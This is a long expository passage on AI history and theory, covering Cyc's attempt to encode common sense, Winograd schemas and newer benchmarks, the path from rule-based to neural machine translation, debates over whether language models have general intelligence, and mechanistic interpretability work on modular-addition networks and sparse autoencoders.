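Doug Lenat made by far the largest attempt to write down common sense. He started Cyc (from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, after concluding that programs could not learn much, or understand language, until they had a broad stock of knowledge. He planned to supply this knowledge by hand.

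Lenat and colleagues mainly wanted to encode what encyclopedia writers assume their readers know, more than the encyclopedia itself. They started with a short encyclopedia entry on coke, the fuel. They encoded the stated facts, such as that coke is grey and porous, and moved any that also applied to other things to a more general heading. Then they looked for what the entry left unstated. For instance, it did not explain why anyone would turn coal into coke. The reader has to know that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials.

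At that stage each article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team expected this to fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, mostly a paragraph long. Assuming each person could enter a paragraph a day, the team estimated that entering them all would take about 150 person-years. They gave themselves roughly a decade. They also wrote that they would have to rethink the entire project if they could not represent an example of each of some 400 types of article within a few years.

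The target soon grew to about 100 million axioms (Lenat, Guha and colleagues, 1990, *Cyc*). Five years later, *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported a person-century of work and about a million axioms entered by hand. One was that you have to be awake to eat. Another was that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table.

The team also had to change the design. You can usually see a person's nose, but not in the dark, and you usually can't see their heart, except during heart surgery. So Lenat's team treated most statements as true by default and sorted them into hundreds of contexts, such as weddings, camping trips and driving a car. They stopped looking for one general theory of time or causality and wrote several small ones for common cases. They also gave up the guarantee that the program would find every conclusion that follows from its axioms, because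 keeping it would have made the program too slow. Lenat presented these changes as practical lessons, and they probably were. But they also meant that people had to anticipate the contexts, which is much of the relevance problem.

Lenat had expected Cyc to reach a critical mass in the mid-1990s and then acquire most further knowledge by reading and learning. In 1995 he thought this transition was close and had very high hopes for the next ten years, but it did not happen. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, reports that the system eventually contained 30 million rules and had cost 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years. Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence.

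Cyc found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a commercial version that flagged a possible case of insider trading. It had found from an organisational chart that two people once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. This is a common-sense inference, and an investigator could check every step. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) considered such checkable reasoning Cyc's main advantage over language models and proposed combining the two.

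Outside opinions of Cyc range from respectful to scathing. Wired's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, admired its scope but found it unwieldy, and thought its biggest problem for researchers was that it was proprietary. Because outsiders could hardly test Cyc, nobody can say with much confidence which part of the plan failed. Perhaps 30 million rules were too few, or the program could not find the right ones in time. Nobody has come closer than Cyc to writing common sense down in forty years of trying, but one failed project does not prove that people cannot do it.

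### Dreyfus and know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of failure since the 1960s. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later editions, he argued that everyday know-how does not consist of facts and rules. People know how far to stand from someone they are talking to. They move closer in a noisy room and further away from someone with a cold, though nobody taught them a rule for this or could state a complete one. Dreyfus thought that people acquire such skills by living in a body among other people, and that rules mainly help beginners.

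He also argued that adding contexts to the rules, as Lenat later did, only postpones the difficulty. A program must recognise a wedding before it can apply the rules for weddings, and to do that it must pick out the relevant features, such as the white dress. But which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the program must also recognise.

Researchers who worked with logic replied that people may follow rules without being aware of them, as speakers do with grammar. They also said that Dreyfus had listed problems for them to solve without proving that any was insoluble. McCarthy, for one, regarded context as something to formalise. Others partly agreed with Dreyfus. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks at MIT began building robots that reacted directly to what they sensed, with no stored description of the world. Dreyfus approved of the direction, but objected that such robots avoided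 the relevance problem because their designers had fixed in advance what the robots would respond to.

Cyc's history supports Dreyfus's diagnosis. The diagnosis is a much weaker objection to the building claim, because a trained network does not need anyone to state the rules either. Dreyfus saw this possibility, and in the 1992 edition he treated neural networks as more promising than logic. But he doubted that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from its examples as people do.

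### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test of common sense in 2011 that needs no body. It consists of pairs of sentences such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The task is to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar does not help, because the two sentences have the same structure. Counting which words tend to occur together should not help much either, since only one word differs. A program that guesses gets half the answers right. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, who had published a pair of this kind in 1972.

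Lenat had used a similar pair of sentences in 1995, in which police arrest demonstrators because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence. He wrote that statistics could not settle such questions, but that they would be trivial for a program with a few facts about police and demonstrators.

For several years the results seemed to bear him out. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance, 57.1%, to 2018. A year later a language model called RoBERTa reached 90.1%, close to what people score. Researchers had trained RoBERTa to fill in missing words in a very large amount of text, and then on tens of thousands of similar problems. A simple way to use such a model is to replace "it" with each candidate and choose the sentence the model rates as more probable. Without being given any rule about containers, the model rates "The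 trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big" higher because that sentence resembles what people write.

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) reviewed this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the test with Levesque, and they did not conclude that machines now had common sense. One reason for doubt was that some of the sentences turned out to be easier than intended. In one, a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, and a program can get this right just by associating racing cars with speed. RoBERTa also scored only 79% on WinoGrande, the larger and more carefully filtered collection its extra training problems came from, while people scored 94%. And choosing between two nouns is a small part of common sense, since being able to answer the trophy question doesn't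 imply being able to pack a suitcase.

### Newer tests

Larger language models have since closed most of the gap on WinoGrande, so researchers have looked for questions in which the obvious approach is wrong. SimpleBench is a private set of about 200 such questions. In one, someone puts several ice cubes into a hot frying pan every minute, and the task is to say how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because they melt, but the question includes enough numbers to calculate a different answer with simple algebra. When the test appeared in 2024, the best model scored about 42%, and a small group of ordinary people averaged about 84%. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%.

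In February 2026 a simpler question circulated online: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? Several leading chatbots recommended walking because the distance was so short, while others pointed out that the car has to get there too. The chatbots that failed could certainly have answered correctly if asked whether a car wash requires a car. They failed to use that fact when it was relevant, which is the kind of error that interested Fodor.

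*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) argues that language models are still brittle and that Lenat and Marcus were right to say they match patterns instead of reasoning. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because the models have improved rapidly on questions written to defeat them. People also fall for trick questions, and some would get the car wash question wrong. The evidence is much worse for machines that have to act, since robots still often fail at simple household tasks.

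### Two routes to common sense

Machines have therefore acquired much of the common sense that people can test in writing, and much less of the kind people use with their hands. The language models learned it from text that people had written for other purposes, not from an analysis of how people think. Lenat's team attempted such an analysis by asking what a reader must know to follow a text, and after four decades had a product with a few specialised uses. This counts in favour of the building claim and against the idea that successes in AI generally come from working out how the mind does something.

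Cyc is easier to explain than a language model, but less capable. Its users can read each of its rules and follow each of its deductions. Researchers can state a language model's learning rule, but nobody can list what the model has learned about suitcases, or give the procedure that determines whether its answer accounts for the car having to come along. There may be no short description to find. If common sense consists of tens of millions of loosely connected facts and habits, a complete description would be about as long as Cyc, and people could understand it only as they understand a telephone directory, by looking up individual entries.

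The two methods also differ in how far they carried over to other work. Each new use of Cyc required its staff to interview experts and enter what they learned, much as someone had to describe every puzzle to the General Problem Solver. Language models learned to resolve pronouns through training that was not specific to pronouns, or even to common sense.

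## Language and the general-purpose models that grew from it

The training that gave language models their common sense grew out of work on a narrower problem, translating one language into another. In the 1950s researchers tackled it with dictionaries and rules of grammar. Over the next sixty years they gave up the grammar rules and then most of the other parts they had written by hand. The resulting programs translate well and, to most people's surprise, can also write code and solve research problems in mathematics.

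### The box in the pen

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six rules. One rule swapped two neighbouring words, so that the Russian "general major" became "major general". Others chose between two translations of a word by checking a code on the word before or after it. Léon Dostert's Georgetown team had picked sentences that suited the six rules, but he thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years.

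The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, explained in 1960 why he had given up on fully automatic, high-quality translation. In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Grammar cannot distinguish the two meanings, since both are nouns. A program would have to know how big toy boxes and pens are, and there is no end to such facts. Bar-Hillel called the idea of supplying a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", though Lenat began writing something very like one in 1984.

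In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government had asked to review machine translation, reported that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and most American funding stopped for about a decade. ALPAC was right about the programs of the time. It also recommended basic research on language, which was sensible on the assumption, later shown to be wrong, that people have to understand language before machines can translate it.

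### SHRDLU

Joseph Weizenbaum's dialogue program ELIZA (1966) kept a conversation going by turning people's statements into questions, without any representation of what they were talking about. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, did represent its subject, a simulated table with blocks, pyramids and a box. It controlled a simulated robot arm above the table and answered typed questions about the objects.

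SHRDLU turned phrases into small programs. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", it built a procedure that checked whether each object on the table was a block, was red, had equal sides and had a pyramid on top. If someone asked it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were three, it replied that it did not know which one they meant. It could also explain why it had moved a block, because it kept a record of its goals.

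Winograd's program is about as close as anyone has come to meeting the understanding claim for conversation. He could explain how it interpreted each phrase and worked out its reply, but only because the table held a few objects with a few exact properties that the program could check. There is no similar check for whether someone is a friend or whether an apology is sincere. Researchers failed to extend the method to ordinary conversation, and by the 1980s Winograd doubted that it could succeed.

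### IBM's statistical models

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested treating a Russian text as English in code. A group at IBM acted on this idea forty years later, and Peter Brown and colleagues described the result in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

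*P*(*e*) · *P*(*f* | *e*)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English. The second is the probability that a translator would turn *e* into *f*. The program estimated both probabilities by counting, mainly in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French.

These records show which sentences correspond, but not which words do. The program can work that out from repetition. Suppose it has only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first it treats all three French words as equally likely translations of each English word. It then divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the paired phrase, in proportion to the current probabilities, and recalculates the probabilities from the credit:

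| Probability | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" becomes "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "the" becomes "maison" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "house" becomes "maison" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

"La" gains probability as a translation of "the" because the two words appear together twice. Once "the" accounts for more of "la", that leaves "house" to account for "maison". After many rounds, the probabilities approach the correct dictionary.

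The basic method needs no French grammar and no dictionary. In an early test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, it translated about half of 73 sentences acceptably. In US government evaluations a few years later, IBM's system produced more fluent but less faithful English translations than Systran, a commercial program built on years of hand-written rules. Fred Jelinek, who headed IBM's speech recognition group, reportedly joked that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist.

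Engineers still had to choose the features that translation programs used in the 2000s. The programs scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of these features, such as how common a phrase was or how far it had moved from its original place. Choosing features became laborious. *11,001 New Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, a 2009 paper by David Chiang and colleagues, added thousands more.

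Starting in 2014, researchers replaced the engineers' features with a neural network that learned what was relevant from pairs of sentences. Google began switching its translation service to such a network in 2016. By then researchers had given up both the linguists' grammar and the engineers' features, and people supplied only the network's layout, the learning rule and the examples.

### Predicting the next word

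The next thing to go was the translated examples. A language model trains on ordinary text, and its task is to predict the next word. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only part of a word.) For each position, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The error is

*L* = −ln *P*(the word that actually comes next)

If the text continues with "pen" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.1, the error is 2.30. If it had given 0.2, the error would be 1.61. The computer then adjusts the weights with the same update that trains a network to recognise photographs.

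Grammar, translation and facts all help with prediction, though this rule mentions none of them. A network that has to continue "The French for house is" will make a smaller error if its weights somehow encode the word "maison". In 2020 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-3 could translate new sentences after being given a few examples of English sentences with their French translations. OpenAI had not trained it specifically to translate, and about 93% of the words in its training text were English.

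Developers now train the model further after this stage. In one method, people compare the model's answers and the learning rule makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another, the model attempts problems with checkable solutions and gets a reward for solving them.

### One step of attention

Most language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, lets the network change its representation of a word according to the words around it. For example, the network can represent "pen" differently in "the pig pen" and "the ink pen", where the word has different meanings.

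The network represents each word as a list of numbers. It multiplies this list by learned weights to produce three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query of "pen" determines which kinds of words will influence it. Each word's key determines how well that word matches the query, and its value is what it contributes.

To keep the arithmetic short, let each query and key be a single number, and let the query of "pen" be 1. Each value has two numbers, which could stand for "enclosure" and "writing":

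| Word | Key | Score (query × key) | *e* to the power of the score | Share of the total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| pig | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| pen | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The network multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results, which gives (2.24, 0.24). On its own, "pen" had equal amounts of both meanings, and now "enclosure" is far ahead. If "ink" replaced "pig", with the same key but a value of (0, 3), the result would be (0.24, 2.24). In general, for a query *q*, keys *k*ⱼ and values *v*ⱼ,

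output = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ · exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

where *d* is the number of entries in a key, here 1. The network adds the output to its representation of the word and passes it on.

GPT-3 performs 96 such operations side by side in each of 96 layers, with other simple calculations in between, and has 175 billion weights. The example used labels such as "enclosure", but in a real network nobody chooses what the numbers stand for, and most of them do not stand for any single thing people have a name for.

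### Grown, not crafted

The prediction error, the attention formula and the weight update fit on a page, and Karpathy's 200-line program contains all of them. But no one has written down the procedure that a trained model uses to answer a question about French history. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but they did not decide what any particular weight should do.

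The book's online supplement, *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that a short description may not exist because a model is so large that the machinery behind one kind of behaviour could occur in a thousand places, for a different accidental reason in each. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI today to alchemy. Researchers have traced some small circuits inside language models, but they cannot yet explain a whole model.

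People who are far more impressed by the models agree. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, believes that they already have general intelligence, but he told Erika Johnson in an article for the University of California that "we do not understand why we were successful".

### How general the models are

Many tests of AI use questions that resemble something on the internet. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to avoid this. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Ordinary people can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

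In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, and many headlines used that number. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the second also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the software. The lower score is better for comparing models, because they all get the same harness. But a person playing the games does not forget their reasoning after every move, so the higher score is not obviously unfair.

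OpenAI had noticed the effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compression, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

Either way, the improvement within six months was enormous. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the pieces. That looks a lot like working out a suitable representation, which people had to do for Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver.

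Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%, on a version the maintainers had since corrected.

AI has done less well at research without a checkable answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases and came out before Astra.

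The most recent scores, from November 2026, are higher but still uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the new GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a combined index. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads an early test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world, with a score of 79. This lead is hard to reconcile with how often the original Astra failed to handle objects, but the tests and the models differ.

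Reliability is a weak point. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports a best score of 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, on a test of factual recall that also tracks how often models make things up. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's own result on a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A model with an independent 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would do about as well, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62.

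### Is this general intelligence?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks think so. They argued in a *Nature* comment early in 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current models meet any standard people would apply to one another. According to Johnson, they define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

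- The Turing-test tier requires ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 study by other researchers at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries.

They think the models have passed the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement because hardly anyone passes it. They also draw on human examples to argue that making things up does not rule out general intelligence, since people have false memories, and that lacking a body does not either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

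The Hawking comparison is weaker than it looks, because he grew up with a working body. But the general strategy is sound, since a standard that most people would fail cannot be a requirement for having general intelligence at all.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the comment mistakes test scores for flexibility. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence.) Developers can train models on questions very like those in a test, and the models may then fail in situations that differ only slightly. They add that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, including photographs they haven't seen before, without having anything like a human concept of a person. In one comparison, people and language models often agreed on the reliability of news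 sources, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

The news-source result is a good objection, because a system that cannot tell when it lacks evidence will do badly in unfamiliar situations. The broader point about processes matters for the claim about the brain, but not for whether a machine has an ability. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise objects that the comment assumes functionalism, roughly the view that what a system does determines whether it has a mind. But if general intelligence is the ability to solve problems in very different domains, we can judge it by performance without deciding whether the system has a mind.

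Marcus accepts the building claim but expects a design other than a language model to fulfil it. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that language models will probably never deliver what their developers promised, though some other system could.

The psychologist Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, complains that people choose the problem, the training data, the number and type of layers, the measure of success and the prompt, while the machine only adjusts numbers. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He also argues that models cannot have the kind of insight needed to solve the puzzle of the chessboard with missing corners, so they can solve it only if someone has already published the solution.

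Roitblat's claim about insight now looks weaker. ARC-AGI-3 uses unpublished games, and OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-unsolved problem about networks. His list of human contributions is still accurate, but it proves less than he thinks. Evolution supplied the layout of a child's brain, and parents choose much of what the child learns from, but nobody concludes that the child is not intelligent. His point that people still pick the problems is stronger.

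Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as matching a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas that psychologists distinguish, including reasoning, memory and speed. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at a little under 60%. Both models got zero for storing new long-term memories.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also list ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. They would give the same private tests to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. They keep the ten results separate so that a high score in mathematics can't hide a low one in memory. But they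 say several of the faculties, including learning, lack good tests. They also recommend testing a model together with its harness, and admit that this is a bit like calling someone more intelligent because they have a calculator.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it gets. AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess, so by this measure it learns inefficiently, however well it plays. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are impressive by the same measure because it needed so few moves to learn each game, though they are less impressive if the text it trained on counts as practice.

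General intelligence may not be a single thing that can be measured. Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the concept meaningless. He says even the general factor in IQ tests is only a variable, like horsepower, which does not explain how a car moves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, keep the concept but treat it as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, with no single correct way to weight them. They expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks and hopeless at others that look easy. Neither an absurd mistake nor a brilliant test score therefore proves whether a system has general intelligence.

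The models seem to have a good deal of general intelligence in the ordinary sense, because they learn and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, including some that are new to them. They still lack much of what an employer would expect from a new employee. They are unreliable, they handle objects badly, and they do not normally keep learning after training, except through notes and other software around them. Whether the building claim is already true depends on how much of the human range of abilities one requires, but it has become much harder to argue that no program could be generally intelligent.

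### Do the models explain human language?

Linguists disagree about whether the models reveal anything about people. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that the models do not. Chomsky thinks children learn language from little evidence because they are born with knowledge of what human languages can be like. On his view, a system that would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one cannot explain how children do this.

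Steven Piantadosi argued the reverse in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023). The models produce grammatical sentences without having been given any grammar, an approach Chomsky's followers had long considered hopeless. He regards the trained models as serious theories of language.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim about impossible languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English in ways found in no human language, for example by shuffling the words or placing a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb. Small models learned these versions less well than English, which counts against the claim. But when Imry Ziv and colleagues tried a range of languages in 2025, a similar model often learned the impossible versions as easily as the real ones.

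The amount of data is a more serious problem. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words before adolescence, while large models train on trillions. The models prove that a learner can acquire grammar from enough text without being born with it, but not that children do it that way. And a theory that consists of billions of unexplained weights does little to help a linguist who wants to know why English speakers say "the big red ball" and not "the red big ball".

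### Success without an explanation

Language is AI's most impressive success, and it owes the least to an analysis of how the ability works. The researchers who did analyse language, from the Georgetown team to Winograd, could explain how their programs worked but could not extend them. Their successors did better each time they dropped another part of the analysis, a pattern that Richard Sutton finds throughout AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Despite the psychological name, researchers introduced attention mainly because earlier networks handled long sentences poorly.

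Language models have generalized to a wider range of tasks than any other method in the history of AI. AlphaZero needed a new network for each game, whereas a single language model can now translate, program, do mathematics and play games it has never encountered. This strongly supports the claim that general intelligence can be built. It also weakens the idea that researchers will get there by breaking intelligence into parts, since nobody separated these abilities and solved them one by one.

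Very little supports the understanding claim except a learning rule that a student can master in a week. Marr's complaint about AI suggested testing understanding by asking whether people can predict where a system will fail. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Sol, knew all its weights, and had watched it solve hard math problems, but was still puzzled when it did badly at a set of simple puzzle games.

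## Recovering the algorithm from a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedures inside trained networks. They can start from a complete list of a network's weights, which is a very good starting point even though it does not explain what the network does. They can also do experiments that no neuroscientist can do on a living brain. They can read the activity of every unit, change any weight or activation, and rerun the network on exactly the same input to see what difference the change made. If learned programs prove hard to reverse-engineer even under these conditions, the prospects for reverse-engineering the brain look poor.

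### A network that learned clock arithmetic

The clearest success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock because the count starts again after 12. The network had to add two numbers between 0 and 112, with the count returning to 0 after 112. It received the numbers as 113 different symbols, with nothing to indicate their order or size.

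There are 12,769 possible questions of this kind, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking. The jump suggested that the network had learned a method and was no longer relying on memorised answers.

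The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, with the numbers 0 to 11. To add 10 and 5, the network would do the following:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle, 30° further round for each hour. The number 10 is at 300°, and its cosine and sine are 0.5 and −0.87. The number 5 is at 150°, which gives −0.87 and 0.5.
2. It combines these four values to get the point for the sum of the two angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

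   cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* · cos *β* − sin *α* · sin *β*

   sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* · cos *β* + cos *α* · sin *β*

Here the results are 0 and 1, which give the point at 90°, or 3 o'clock. The extra full turn disappears because 450° and 90° are the same point.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the point from step 2. The number 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 score 0.87.

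The wrong answers next to the right one come uncomfortably close. With 113 numbers on the circle they would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles at once, on which each step covers a different angle, and adding up the scores. A second circle with steps of 150° already helps on the ordinary clock:

| Distance from the right answer | Score on the 30° circle | Score on the 150° circle | Total |
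|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The real network used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a full turn.

This is a strange way to add, so the claim needs good evidence. Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the network's numbers. The weights that encode the inputs contained only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any significant extent, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. A formula made of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of question and possible answer.

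The more convincing tests changed the network. When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the error rose sharply. When they deleted everything except those five, the error fell by 70%, so the rest had only been noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with values from short trigonometric formulas, and the network answered as accurately as before.

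Their account also explained the late jump. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and saw the method develop between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new questions was still low. The training procedure also kept shrinking the weights, which favours a compact method over thousands of memorised answers. The jump came when this shrinking removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a later theory of the competition between the method and memorisation predicted that a network could also "ungrok", or lose its ability to answer new questions, and experiments confirmed this.

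This easily meets the understanding claim's standard, because people know what the network computes and the steps it uses, and they can predict the effects of interfering with it.

### The same sum by another method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. The method above has to multiply values from one number by values from the other, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network averaged the two points instead.

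On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the point halfway between each pair lies on the line through the centre and 3. On a clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, and the point halfway between them lies on the same line, on the other side of the centre. The line therefore identifies the sum. Such lines cut the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this method the pizza and the other one the clock.

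A pizza network should struggle to add numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because the point halfway between them is always the centre, whatever their sum. On a clock face, this is true of 12 and 6, which add up to 6, and of 1 and 7, which add up to 8. When the researchers left the network only one circle, its accuracy averaged 33% and fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as expected. With three circles, each of which places different pairs of numbers opposite each other, accuracy reached 91%. The difference between the numbers did not affect the clock network's accuracy.

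Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complicated methods. So a small change in a network's design can produce a different algorithm from the same training data, and an explanation of one network may not apply to another. But researchers could tell the two methods apart, which they could hardly have done from the networks' correct answers alone.

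Researchers took years to work through even this toy problem. Zhong and colleagues had verified one step of the pizza only by listing its results for every possible input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) set out to explain how the network performs that step. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that the clock and the pizza are different ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure. In this procedure, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set.

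### Features and superposition

Most units in the addition network respond to a single frequency, but a unit in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes it nearly useless as a clue to the algorithm. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units.

For example, suppose a model uses two units to represent three concepts, with activity (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. The two units together show which of the three a text is about, but the first unit alone doesn't distinguish taxes from rain. The scheme fails if two concepts occur together, since cats plus taxes gives (0.5, 0.87), which looks like the opposite of rain. But any given text involves very few of the concepts a model can represent, so such collisions are rare enough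 for the scheme to be worthwhile.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's activity **x** as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Each item, called a feature, has a fixed direction **d**ᵢ and a strength *f*ᵢ that varies with the text. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖**x** − Σᵢ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + *λ* · Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

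The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activity, and the second discourages using many features at once. *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and label the feature, for example "Texas". The label is their interpretation, so they still have to check it by experiment.

### Tracing a language model's steps

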